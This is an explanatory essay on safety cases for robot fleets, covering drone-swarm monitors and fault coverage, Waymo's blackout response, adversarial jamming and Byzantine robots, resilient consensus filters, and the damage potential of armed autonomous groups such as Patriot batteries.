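The swarm software is too unpredictable to certify by ordinary means, so a separate monitor, on its own hardware, checks each drone's navigation, propulsion and communication and can override the swarm software. If a motor fails, the monitor limits the drone's speed. If satellite positioning becomes too imprecise, the drone lands, and if it loses contact with the swarm, it returns to base. The monitor also reports the drone's condition to the other drones, which take over its share of the search.

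The target for a single crash determines how good the monitor has to be. Let F be the rate of dangerous faults in the flight computer, C the share of them that the monitor catches, and M the rate at which the monitor itself fails undetected. Then

crash rate ≈ F × (1 − C) + M

With F = 10⁻⁴ and M = 10⁻⁸ per hour, keeping the crash rate below 10⁻⁷ requires

1 − C < (10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸) / 10⁻⁴ = 0.0009

So the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults. If the flight computer were ten times less reliable, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.991%.

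Nobody has built the monitor or flown the swarm, and the values of F and M are assumptions. To show 99.91% coverage with 95% confidence, engineers would have to cause about 3,300 representative faults, and the monitor would have to catch them all. Showing a crash rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour from flights alone would take about 30 million crash-free flight hours.

Some of the calculations also need rechecking. The monitor has to react before a faulty drone tips too far to recover. With the paper's sample values, its formula gives a limit of about 93 milliseconds, but the monitor in the worked example takes 100. The fault in that example is milder than the worst case, so the drone might recover, but the design has no margin.

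The collision target has less support than the crash target. Giacomossi and colleagues analyse collisions with a fault tree, a diagram of which failures must combine to cause an accident, but they assign no probabilities to it. They estimate how often bad instructions from the swarm software would get past the monitor and risk a collision, but they compare the result with the crash target of 10⁻⁷ instead of the collision target of 10⁻⁹. With 99.91% coverage, the fleet would meet the collision target only if the swarm software sent a dangerous instruction no more than about once in 900,000 hours, which is demanding for software that the design treats as untrusted.

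### Where the independence assumptions fail

The framework assumes that backup systems fail independently. Each drone has two navigation channels, each with a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the paper multiplies these to get 10⁻⁸ for losing both. If 5% of failures had a cause shared by both channels, the beta-factor model would put the rate at about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times the crash target. To meet the target, shared causes would have to account for less than about 0.09% of failures.

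The defences against collision have a similar weakness. In the fault tree, drones on a collision course hit each other only if both the swarm's planning and each drone's own avoidance system fail. But both run on the same mission computer, which has no backup. If it crashes, the monitor should notice and send the drone to safety, but the drone may have to get there without active collision avoidance.

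Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor and the mission computer could share a power supply or clock, but they leave the effects of such shared causes to later work. They do not calculate what happens when one cause affects many drones, in which case the monitor's responses could make matters worse. Landing is sensible for one drone that has lost satellite positioning, but if jamming affects the whole swarm, every drone lands wherever it is and no healthy drones remain to take over the search.

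If the drones lost the radio network, they would all fly home at once. The design gives each drone its own height for the return flight, which helps in a small swarm. But if the drones may fly between 30 and 120 metres and need 10 metres between layers, only ten heights are available. A larger swarm would have to return in groups. If satellite positioning failed as well, drones in the upper layers would start to land, descending through the layers below.

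In this design, failures that share a cause are therefore not independent. The single-drone calculation may still be useful if tests support its values, but a safety case for the swarm needs extra claims, for example that losing satellite positioning over the whole search area will not cause a collision. Testing that claim requires disabling positioning for every drone at once.

### Whether a car stopped in a lane is safe

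Robotaxis raise the same question about what a vehicle does when it cannot continue. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that stopping in a live traffic lane should not automatically count as reaching a minimal risk condition. He has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to that term's definition in SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation.

Smith's argument depends on the difference between levels 3 and 4. A level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, while a level 3 system can count on someone to take over. Smith accepts that a car is level 4 if, while waiting for remote help, it keeps moving safely or stops somewhere that really is low-risk. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. He made this argument before the blackout, when he did not know what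 Waymo's cars do while they wait. He sees the blocked junctions as an illustration of why the definition needs a minimum.

Waymo says its software controls the car at all times and does not rely solely on remote assistants. A car can be under its software's control and still wait for a person, as in the blackout, when some cars' software kept them at a junction until someone answered.

The level matters for regulation, but a safety case can avoid the dispute by defining an acceptable stop. The operator could require the car to stop outside traffic lanes, off tram tracks and clear of fire-station exits. A car with failed brakes may have to stop in a lane, and human drivers also get stuck in traffic. The safety case should therefore treat a stop in a lane as a hazard until the car is moved, and include a time limit and a plan for moving it.

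### Stopping the fleet as a separate claim

The safety case needs separate evidence that the operator can stop the whole fleet without blocking the city. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

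Waymo paused service as city officials were advising people to stay off the streets, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. It then told cars to pull over and brought them back in stages. Waymo said it did this to avoid adding to the congestion and to keep the way clear for emergency vehicles. It told Fortune that most passengers had completed their trips before the cars parked or returned. The mayor said that Waymo cleared its cars after he called its chief executive, but that the company needed to be more proactive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

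Koopman is probably right about the timing, since Waymo suspended rides almost an hour after requests for help surged. But an earlier suspension might have left some people with few ways home, because the blackout had also reduced local train and tram services. An operator can reduce this harm by first refusing only new rides in the affected area, at the first sign of trouble, and clearing the remaining cars only if the trouble grows.

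The right way to stop also depends on what has gone wrong. If the assistants are overloaded, cars that can still drive safely should leave the traffic lanes. If the driving software has started to miss pedestrians, sending every car across the city to a depot could cause more harm than stopping nearby. The safety case should state which kind of stop each emergency needs and who can order it.

Koopman is more concerned about an earthquake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes him as saying that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require proof that operators could handle one. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want operators with fleets above a certain size to need extra permits. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations.

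Waymo's December statement promised software updates for power cuts, better emergency protocols and revised training for first responders, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). These may help in an earthquake, but they are not the proof Koopman wants. An earthquake can block roads, cut communications and damage depots at the same time, so success in a blackout drill would prove little about how the fleet would handle one. Koopman suggests mock disaster drills with city officials. Smith and Matthew Wansley, another legal scholar, also want plans for when assistants and recovery crews are overwhelmed, and for people who depend on driverless cars to leave the area.

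A forecast can trigger a stop. Days after the blackout, Waymo paused service in San Francisco again when forecasters warned of flash floods, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. When there is no forecast, the trigger has to come from the fleet itself.

### A sample argument for a power cut

The example uses the same fleet of 200 cars as the test plan, in a city that can tolerate ten stopped in traffic lanes. "A city-wide power cut will not block emergency routes" is too vague to test, so the operator rewrites it:

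*With up to 200 of our cars on the road, in at least 99 of 100 city-wide power cuts, no car will delay an emergency vehicle by more than two minutes, and no more than ten cars will stand in traffic lanes at once.*

The limit of ten would not protect emergency routes by itself. If they make up a tenth of the city's traffic lanes and ten cars stop in random places, the chance that at least one is on an emergency route is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The argument therefore needs a separate sub-claim that cars leave those routes.

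| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Cars cross dark junctions without waiting for advice | 299 simulated power cuts with no failure; logs of real crossings | Real drivers may behave less predictably than simulated ones |
| The operator detects the power cut within two minutes | Replays of data from past outages | A cut that spreads slowly can look like several small faults |
| Cars leave emergency routes even without a network connection | Closed-track tests with the network switched off | Other traffic may box them in |
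| Cars find legal places to stop | A list checked with the fire department; a full-fleet drill | Other drivers may take the spaces |
| Fire crews can move any remaining car within two minutes | Timed trials with several crews | A crew on duty may not have had the training |

The third sub-claim is needed because a power cut can also disable the mobile network. Axios reported that some experts suspected a network failure had stranded the cars in San Francisco. Waymo later blamed slow answers from its assistants, but the next power cut could cause both problems.

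The stop trigger has four stages:

1. If cars report five dark traffic lights within ten minutes, the system tells the fleet that the area has no power and stops accepting rides there.
2. If four cars are standing in traffic lanes at once, or urgent requests wait more than 30 seconds for an assistant, all cars in the area leave the emergency routes and park in the nearest listed places.
3. A car that loses its connection for a minute does the same without waiting for an order.
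4. Service resumes only after the power returns and a person has confirmed that no car is blocking a road.

The threshold of four cars is a compromise between false alarms and delay. At the stop rate assumed in the test plan, three stops would overlap by chance about every 23 days, but four would do so only about once in two years. Waiting for ten would leave no time to act. A false order would make every car in the area park at once, so the operator should test that case too.

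Parking may be the hardest part. If each of the 200 cars has a 95% chance of finding a place, an average of ten will remain in traffic lanes, and the number will exceed the limit about 42% of the time. To keep that chance below 1%, each car must succeed about 97.6% of the time, even if the cars' chances are independent. They won't be independent in a real power cut, because one jam can stop dozens of cars from reaching their parking places.

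A reviewer should not accept the 99% claim on this evidence. The 299 simulations support a failure rate below 1% only within the simulator, which leaves no allowance for simulator errors or failures of the other four sub-claims. If the operator also ran five full drills without a failure, the drills alone would still be compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

The city could instead approve a smaller fleet. If each of 50 cars independently had the same 95% chance of parking, the chance of more than ten remaining in traffic lanes would be below one in 10,000. Even if a jam trapped all 50, the recovery crews would have a quarter as many cars to move. One car could still block a fire engine, so the sub-claims about emergency routes and fire crews would need the same evidence as before.

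The approval should also state when the safety case expires. The operator would have to revise it before adding cars beyond the approved number or changing how the cars handle dark junctions, and after any real power cut in which a sub-claim failed.

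## Redoing the failure analysis when an opponent wants the failure

The safety case for a power cut treats failures as accidents. Accident analysis multiplies the probabilities of rare events, but an opponent looks for the rare combination that defeats the group and causes it, so a low historical frequency offers little reassurance.

Suppose a group of drones gets lost only if its main and backup navigation systems both fail on the same mission. Each fails by accident on one mission in 10,000, independently of the other.

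| Faults the opponent can cause at will | Chance that both systems fail on a mission |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ |
| One | 10⁻⁴ |
| Both | Close to 1 |

An opponent can also disable the main navigation and wait for the backup to fail. If the main navigation stays disabled through 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one backup failure is 9.5%. If both faults were accidents, the chance of a joint failure in 1,000 missions would be 1 in 100,000.

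If an attempt to cause a fault succeeds with probability a, the chance of that fault rises from p to p + (1 − p) × a. With a = 0.5 for each of the two systems and a separate attempt on each, the chance that both fail is about 25%. If a single jammer affects both systems, that chance is about 50%.

These figures apply to missions on which the opponent attacks. It is safer to report the chance of failure given an attack, and to estimate the number of attacks separately, than to multiply the figures by the share of past missions that were attacked. The opponent chooses that share and will probably raise it after finding a weakness.

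Past results also go out of date faster. According to Ukrainian military figures in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, nearly 70% of one type of satellite-guided rocket hit their targets in 2022, about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025, as Russian air defences and electronic warfare adapted. These figures are for a rocket rather than a drone swarm, but an analyst who used the 2022 hit rate in 2025 would often have overestimated it almost ninefold.

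### Going back through the earlier steps

Most of the earlier methods still work, but the questions change.

| Step | Question about accidents | Question about an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident record | How often has this happened? | Has anyone had a reason to cause it yet? |
| Shared items | How often does each one fail? | Who could disable or falsify it, and how many robots would that affect? |
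| Remote support | Can staff handle a surge? | What happens if the link to the staff is the target? |
| Waves and deadlocks | How common are the bad encounters? | How bad is the worst one? |
| Faulty members | How many will fail? | What if the robots that fail are the ones the others depend on? |
| Search for failures | How likely is the failure we found? | How hard would it be for someone else to find it? |
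| Safety case | Is this assumption usually true? | What keeps it true when someone wants it to be false? |

Searching for failures becomes more valuable when an opponent wants to cause one. The test plan for 200 robotaxis left 66 pairs of outages untested. If only one of those pairs would stop the fleet, a pair chosen at random has a 1.5% chance of being that one, but an opponent who has identified it can use it every time. The operator therefore has to repair the weakness or make it hard to reach, even if its simulated probability is extremely low.

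The statistical bounds are much less useful against an opponent. The 299 clean runs in the test plan are evidence only about conditions like the simulated ones, and an opponent can choose others.

### Shared causes that someone switches on

Jamming drowns out a signal with interference, while spoofing replaces it with a false one that the robot accepts. These match the two ways a shared item can fail, by disappearing or by being wrong. β, the share of failures with a common cause, can approach 1 among robots that are in range and depend on the signal.

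Even a peaceful drone show can be jammed. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) cites a Hong Kong show where GPS jamming brought down 46 drones.

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence on drones whose shared links are under threat. Russian forces began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to cheap attack drones in late 2025. According to *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, the terminals let operators control the drones at much longer range and made them more resistant to jamming. But the drones then depended on a service that a foreign company could switch off.

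*Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, reports that SpaceX, which runs Starlink, cut off Russian forces on 5 February 2026 and that they fell back on traditional communications for several days. By 9 February they were bringing in terminals for other satellites and guiding drones through mesh networks, in which each device relays signals for the others. Two weeks later, ISW found that they were still looking for a way to recover the long-range capability they had in January. A failure analysis therefore needs two recovery times, one for restoring some service and one for restoring all of it.

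Ukraine had a similar problem in October, although nobody has shown that an opponent caused it. Its forces rely on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. According to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, new restrictions limited how fast a terminal could move without losing its connection, and troops had to cancel missions. A test with stationary terminals would have missed this fault. A Ukrainian drone commander told AP that the shutdown lasted only one day, but that some missions failed and his regiment lost drones (*What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces*, 2026).

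The effect on air defence as a whole looks smaller. Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet drones fell from 77% to about 74%, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). The share that got through rose from 23% to 26%, an increase of about an eighth. The effect may have been small because some units had other links, or because the average includes many days when the service worked. The dependence on the service remained, and in November President Zelenskyy said that the restrictions were back, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026).

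One defence is to remove the shared link. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries their commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that cable-controlled drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%.

A cable can snag or break, but that normally stops only one drone. Suppose 20 supply drones use radio. An opponent jams all of them on half of their missions, and on the rest each drone has a 5% chance of failing independently. On average 9.5 drones complete a mission, but at least half the time none do. Now suppose the drones use cables, each of which has a 52.5% chance of breaking independently. The average is still 9.5, but the chance that all 20 fail is about 3 in a million. An operator that needs at least some of the drones to arrive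 should prefer the cables.

Drones can also operate without a link by navigating autonomously. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that two zones of jamming over Kyiv block attack drones that depend on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city. However, the drones in an autonomous fleet share the same navigation software.

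### When an opponent provokes the safe response

If an opponent can create the trouble that makes a robot stop, land or return to base, the opponent can also trigger that response.

This already happens in Ukraine. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that jams Russian drones. Some jammed drones keep flying, but others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal, and the unit has learned to use this response to hold them back until they run out of fuel. It has also sent false commands that drones accepted as coming from their own operators, though one of these methods worked only for a time. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary", which applies equally to the defences in this section.

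The best response to a fault can therefore depend on how often someone causes it on purpose. Suppose that landing at once costs 1 unit after an accidental loss of signal, because a crew has to fetch the drone, but 10 units after a provoked one, because the opponent may collect it. Returning to base costs 3 units after an accident and 4 after a provocation. If x is the share of signal losses that are provoked, the average costs are

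landing: 1 + 9x

returning: 3 + x

Landing does less harm as long as x is below 25%. But an opponent who notices that the drones land has a reason to provoke more losses, so x will rise. Returning is safer against such an opponent, because the harm from returning can never exceed 4.

Several changes make a safe response harder to exploit. A drone can count how many times it has turned back, then go home and stay there after the second. It can compare the satellite signal with its own motion sensors before it accepts a sudden jump in position. Drones in a group can also respond differently, so that one provocation doesn't produce the same result in all of them, but the designer then has to keep their paths apart.

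Civil fleets need the same check. In the sample safety case for a power cut, every car in the area parks if four cars are stopped in traffic lanes. Anyone who could stop four cars could take up to 200 out of service. The operator could require a second sign of trouble from a separate source, such as the electricity company, before parking the fleet. That would slow the response to a real emergency, so the operator has to measure the delay.

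### Agreement when one robot lies

An opponent may also capture a robot, take control of it remotely or slip a new one into the group. Unlike a broken robot, such a Byzantine member can deliberately send different messages to different neighbours, chosen to do the most harm.

Suppose a leader orders a group of robots either to continue or to return. The honest robots must all do the same thing, and if the leader is honest, they must follow its order. Each robot knows who sent it a message but can't prove to the others what the message said.

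With three robots, one liar can make this impossible. Call the leader A and the others B and C.

1. A is honest and tells both to continue. C lies to B that A ordered a return. B has heard "continue" from A and "return" from C, and has to continue because A is honest.
2. A lies, telling B to continue and C to return. C honestly reports this to B. B has heard exactly the same messages as before, so it continues again.
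3. In this second case, C has heard "return" from A and "continue" from B. C would have heard the same if A had honestly ordered a return and B had lied, so C has to return.

B continues while C returns, although both are honest. More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep telling each robot a consistent story.

Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. The leader, A, sends its order to the other three, they tell one another what they received, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If D lies, B and C each have two true reports and one false one. If A lies, B, C and D still pass on what they received honestly, so they all end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision.

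The computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars. If 3f robots were enough, three robots could tolerate one liar by each simulating f robots, but the example rules that out. Ten drones can therefore tolerate at most three liars, and 100 at most 33.

The original method takes 9 messages with four robots and one liar, 156 with seven robots and two liars, and 3,609 with ten robots and three liars. Later methods need far fewer, but radio capacity remains a constraint. According to *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026), blockchains and a standard agreement method called Paxos often need too much bandwidth for low-power drone networks. Paxos in its usual form also handles only members that crash, not members that lie.

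Digital signatures make lying harder. If A signs its orders, B can show C the order it received, and two contradictory orders signed by A expose A. Three robots are then enough if messages arrive within a known time. If jamming can delay messages for an unknown time, the group needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures. A captured robot also carries its own key, so its false reports will have valid signatures until the others revoke that key.

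The value of f is the weak point in a fleet with shared software. Suppose an opponent has a 5% chance of taking over each of ten drones. If the takeovers are independent, the chance of losing four or more, which is more than the fleet can tolerate, is about 0.1%. If one software flaw gives access to all ten, that chance is 5%. Agreement also doesn't make the group's decision correct, because ten honest drones that receive the same false position can all agree to fly the wrong way.

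### Filtering out extreme values

Many swarms agree on a number, such as a heading, by having each robot repeatedly replace its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. One robot that never changes its value can make all the others converge to that value, as *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) explains.

For example, four honest robots have headings of 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees, and a hostile one always reports 90. All five receive one another's reports. After one round of averaging, the honest robots head at 28.4 degrees, and after ten rounds they head at about 82 degrees.

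A common defence is the W-MSR filter (for "weighted mean subsequence reduced"). The designer chooses F, the number of hostile robots to tolerate. At every step, each robot does the following, according to *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025):

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
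3. It averages its own value with those that remain.

With F = 1, the robot at 10 degrees discards 90 and moves to 13. The robot at 12 discards both 90 and 10 and moves to 14. The other two also move to 14, and after a few more rounds all four are close to that heading. A liar that reported 16 instead of 90 could shift the group's heading slightly, but not outside the range of the honest robots' starting headings.

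The filter also discards honest values, so it needs a well-connected network. For example, two teams of ten robots might be linked so that each robot hears everyone in its own team and exactly one robot in the other. An opponent would have to remove ten robots to cut this network in two. But if one team starts at 0 degrees and the other at 10, every robot sees a single different value and discards it as extreme, so the teams never agree, even when no robot is lying. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) also shows that high connectivity alone isn't enough for this filter.

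The property that matters is robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots within it, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside that group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the conditions:

- If no robot has more than F hostile neighbours, a (2F + 1)-robust network is enough. It is also enough if the whole network contains F hostile robots that may tell different neighbours different things.
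- If the whole network contains at most F hostile robots, and each sends the same value to everyone, the network has to be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This stricter form of robustness also counts how many robots have enough outside neighbours.

The two teams form only a 1-robust network, and the first condition requires 3 when F = 1.

*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows that a network of 49 or 50 robots can be at most 25-robust. At that level, it can tolerate 12 hostile robots under the first condition, or 24 under the second if its links are arranged suitably. Twenty-four is more than the 16 that the 3f + 1 rule allows for 50 robots, because here a hostile robot has to tell everyone the same lie. An open broadcast can enforce that, unlike private messages.

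Such tolerance requires many links. In a 25-robust network, each robot needs at least 25 neighbours, so 50 robots need at least 625 links, about half of all those possible. Links also change as robots move, and checking whether the network is still robust enough is very slow, because each robot can be placed in one of two groups or in neither. That gives about 3.5 billion arrangements for 20 robots and 7 × 10²³ for 50. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that this check is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It recommends layouts that guarantee enough robustness without a check.

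In *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, Yuan and Ishii (2022) found that relaying values over several hops reduces the number of direct links needed. However, values from distant robots may arrive late. If the network is still too sparse, the designer may have to accept a guarantee of agreement that covers only some of the honest followers. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) gives a method for this, but someone must then decide what the other honest followers should do.

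The robots must also share a value of F before the mission. According to *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a poor estimate can degrade the result or prevent agreement. If F is too low, the robots accept a liar's input, and if it is too high, they discard so much input that they may never agree.

Honest robots can also spread false reports. If nine drones each misjudge a target 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. But if eight copy the ninth, the majority is wrong 10% of the time when the ninth is honest and almost always when it is hostile. *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) simulated a swarm in which honest drones came to repeat a false report. The accuracy of a method that assumed independent errors fell towards zero, while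 the proposed replacement stayed nearly perfect except when hostile drones were both very numerous and very aggressive. A swarm can reduce this risk by having each drone record its own observation before it hears the others.

### Finding and removing hostile members

A filter limits the harm a hostile robot can do but leaves the robot in the group. Removing it requires finding it first, and some newer detection methods look at how robots move.

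In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) studied robots that spread out to watch an area. Each robot covers the part nearest to it, so a hostile one can move to a spot it wants to hide and the others will leave that spot to it. The researchers trained a neural network on 350 simulated tasks with only honest robots. The network estimates how likely each movement is, given the positions of the other robots and the edges of the area. If a robot's movements are too unlikely on average, the swarm marks it as hostile.

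In simulation, the method caught at least 80% of each kind of hostile robot, including kinds that moved gradually to avoid detection, and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of honest ones. Detection rates mostly settled within 30 to 60 seconds (10 to 20 three-second steps). In 206 trials with three to five real robots, the method caught a somewhat smaller share. It struggled most with robots that reported false positions, because the test area was small and their final jump to the true position looked unremarkable.

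A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when hostile robots are rare. With 50 honest robots for every hostile one, the swarm would mark an average of 2.5 honest robots for every 0.8 hostile robots, so about three-quarters of the marked robots would be honest. If the swarm permanently excluded every marked robot, and false alarms were independent from task to task, it would lose 40% of its honest robots in ten tasks. Wenger and colleagues also tested a 1% limit on false alarms, but the method then missed more hostile robots, especially on real hardware.

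Exclusion worked well in their example. The other robots ignored the hostile one's position, spread out again and covered the spot it had tried to hide. But each trial had only one hostile robot, so the results don't cover several working together.

Robots can also accuse one another. In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), each robot signs its accusations and the swarm passes them on until every honest member has the same list. If honest robots never accuse one another, every accusation involves at least one hostile robot. To decide which robots to block, the swarm pairs accusers with robots they have accused, using each robot only once. If it blocks both robots in a pair, each hostile robot can get at most one honest robot blocked. The number of links the swarm needs depends on how many robots are actually hostile, whereas the W-MSR filter needs enough links for the assumed F.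 But if the robots' detector had a 5% false-alarm rate, honest robots would sometimes accuse one another, which would break the method's assumption.

Groups that accept new members during a mission are harder to protect. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues let a swarm vote members out. The robots estimated how much of a floor was white while jointly keeping a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can rewrite. A vote removed any robot named on at least half of the submitted lists, with a minimum of five votes. New robots could vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates.

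In the hardest test, 12 honest robots faced a stream of newcomers, all hostile, with two more arriving for each robot removed. When newcomers could vote after contributing one estimate, the hostile share peaked at 100%. When they had to contribute ten, it still peaked at 80%, but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more hostile robots were joining. The swarm survived a hostile majority because most of the hostile robots couldn't vote yet. A patient opponent could behave well for ten estimates and then attack, so probation delays an attack but doesn't prove that a robot is honest.

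The votes also removed honest robots, particularly when hostile robots stayed close to the average and were hard to distinguish from them. Only the original 12 robots could add to the blockchain, so expelling too many of them could stall it and prevent further removals. Zakir and colleagues found similar patterns in simulation and on real robots, but they ran each simulated setting ten times and each real-robot setting only once.

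Voting is also slow. The simulated robots normally checked for hostile members about every eight minutes, and a vote then took five blocks, at least 15 seconds apart. A robot that turned hostile just after a check could stay in the group for nearly ten minutes, or longer where radio links were sparse. At 20 metres per second, a drone would cover more than 11 kilometres in that time.

An analyst should compare the time needed to remove a hostile member with the time that member needs to do harm. Ten minutes may be acceptable if the danger is a false survey result, since the swarm can discard the bad data afterwards. But if a hostile drone is 50 metres from its neighbour and closing at 10 metres per second, they collide in five seconds. Even the motion detector, which takes 30 to 60 seconds, would be too late, so each drone needs enough space and its own means of getting out of the way.

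## Judging whether an armed group is fit for use

When a robotaxi fleet fails, the cars usually stop, and the harm comes from where they stop. An armed group can fail by attacking the wrong target, and every member with the same flaw can make the same mistake. Stopping isn't always safe, because the group may be protecting people from incoming missiles. Before approving such a group, an official needs to know how many wrong attacks it could make until someone stopped it, and how much harm a mistaken stop would cause.

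### Damage before anyone can intervene

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) proposes measuring the danger of a weapon by its "damage potential", the harm it could do between starting to fail and a person correcting it. That harm depends on the weapon's power, range, ammunition and speed of attack, and on how long the correction takes. Since identical weapons probably share any software flaw, Scharre argues that armed forces must add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation.

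For a group, a simple version is

wrong attacks = units × engagements per minute × minutes to halt

Suppose 40 drones carry four missiles each, and each attacks once every two minutes while it can find targets. A software update makes them all mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. If halting them takes three minutes, they make 40 × 0.5 × 3 = 60 wrong attacks. The table changes one condition at a time.

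| Condition | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| Halt after three minutes | 60 |
| Halt after 30 seconds | 10 |
| Only half the drones have the flawed update | 30 |
| Each drone carries one missile | 40 |
| Four drones are out of radio contact and use all their missiles | 70 |
| No halt order gets through | 160 |

These are upper limits because they assume the drones never run out of friendly vehicles to attack. The three minutes have to cover noticing the error, deciding to stop and getting the order to every drone. A test that times only the radio message will make the group look much safer than it is.

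As with crash rates, a low average can hide this danger. Suppose that human crews make one wrong attack in 1,000, while the drones make one in 10,000. Over 600,000 attacks, the crews make 600 wrong ones and the drones make 60. But the crews' errors are mostly scattered, whereas the drones could make all 60 within three minutes. Scharre points out that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. Which is worse depends on the circumstances, but 60 wrong attacks at once during a tense border stand-off could start a war.

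Requiring a person to approve each attack reduces the damage potential, but it also creates a queue. The 40 drones would send 20 requests a minute, which would fully occupy five people if each decision took 15 seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for the decision, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. Five seconds may be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but it is probably too short to notice that several drones are making the same subtle one, especially if each operator sees only some of the requests.

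A halt can also be the wrong decision. Suppose that letting a failing group continue for another minute would kill 20 people, and switching off a healthy one would leave five people to die in an enemy attack. Halting then saves lives on average if the chance that the group is failing is above 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%. If switching off a healthy group would instead leave 80 people to die, the threshold rises to 80%. Commanders therefore need an option between full operation and a complete stop, such as ordering the group to keep intercepting missiles but ask before attacking anything else.

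### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy battery. The Defense Science Board's official review, *Patriot System Performance* (2005), still judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success.

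The review identifies three shortfalls. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received too little information from other air-defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but this war involved about 41,000 friendly flights and only nine missile engagements.

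With so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate was dangerous. If each of the roughly 60 batteries had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misidentify an aircraft, and two shootings would be an error rate of less than one in a million. Yet two of the 11 engagements the review describes were against friendly aircraft. A tester who reports only the error rate per observation gives a commander little idea of how far to trust the system when it recommends firing.

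According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all and wanted much stricter rules on when to fire. But the system had classified its targets as missiles, so a rule against shooting at aircraft would not have been enough. The review's recommendations include more control for the operators and safe corridors for returning aircraft, which could help even when the classification is wrong.

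The three shootings happened at different times. The first was on 23 March, and Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* places all three in March and April. As with the two Waymo collisions with one pickup, a weakness common to many units appeared more than once before anyone had removed it.

### Drone boats and fighter jets

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to show off its leading drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the two boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention.

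The Reuters account carried by StratNews Global attributes both incidents to a mix of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. This explanation comes from an unnamed person, although videos confirm the collision. Neither incident involved weapons fire, but the collision is relevant to armed groups because a stopped boat is safe only if the others detect it or are warned in time.

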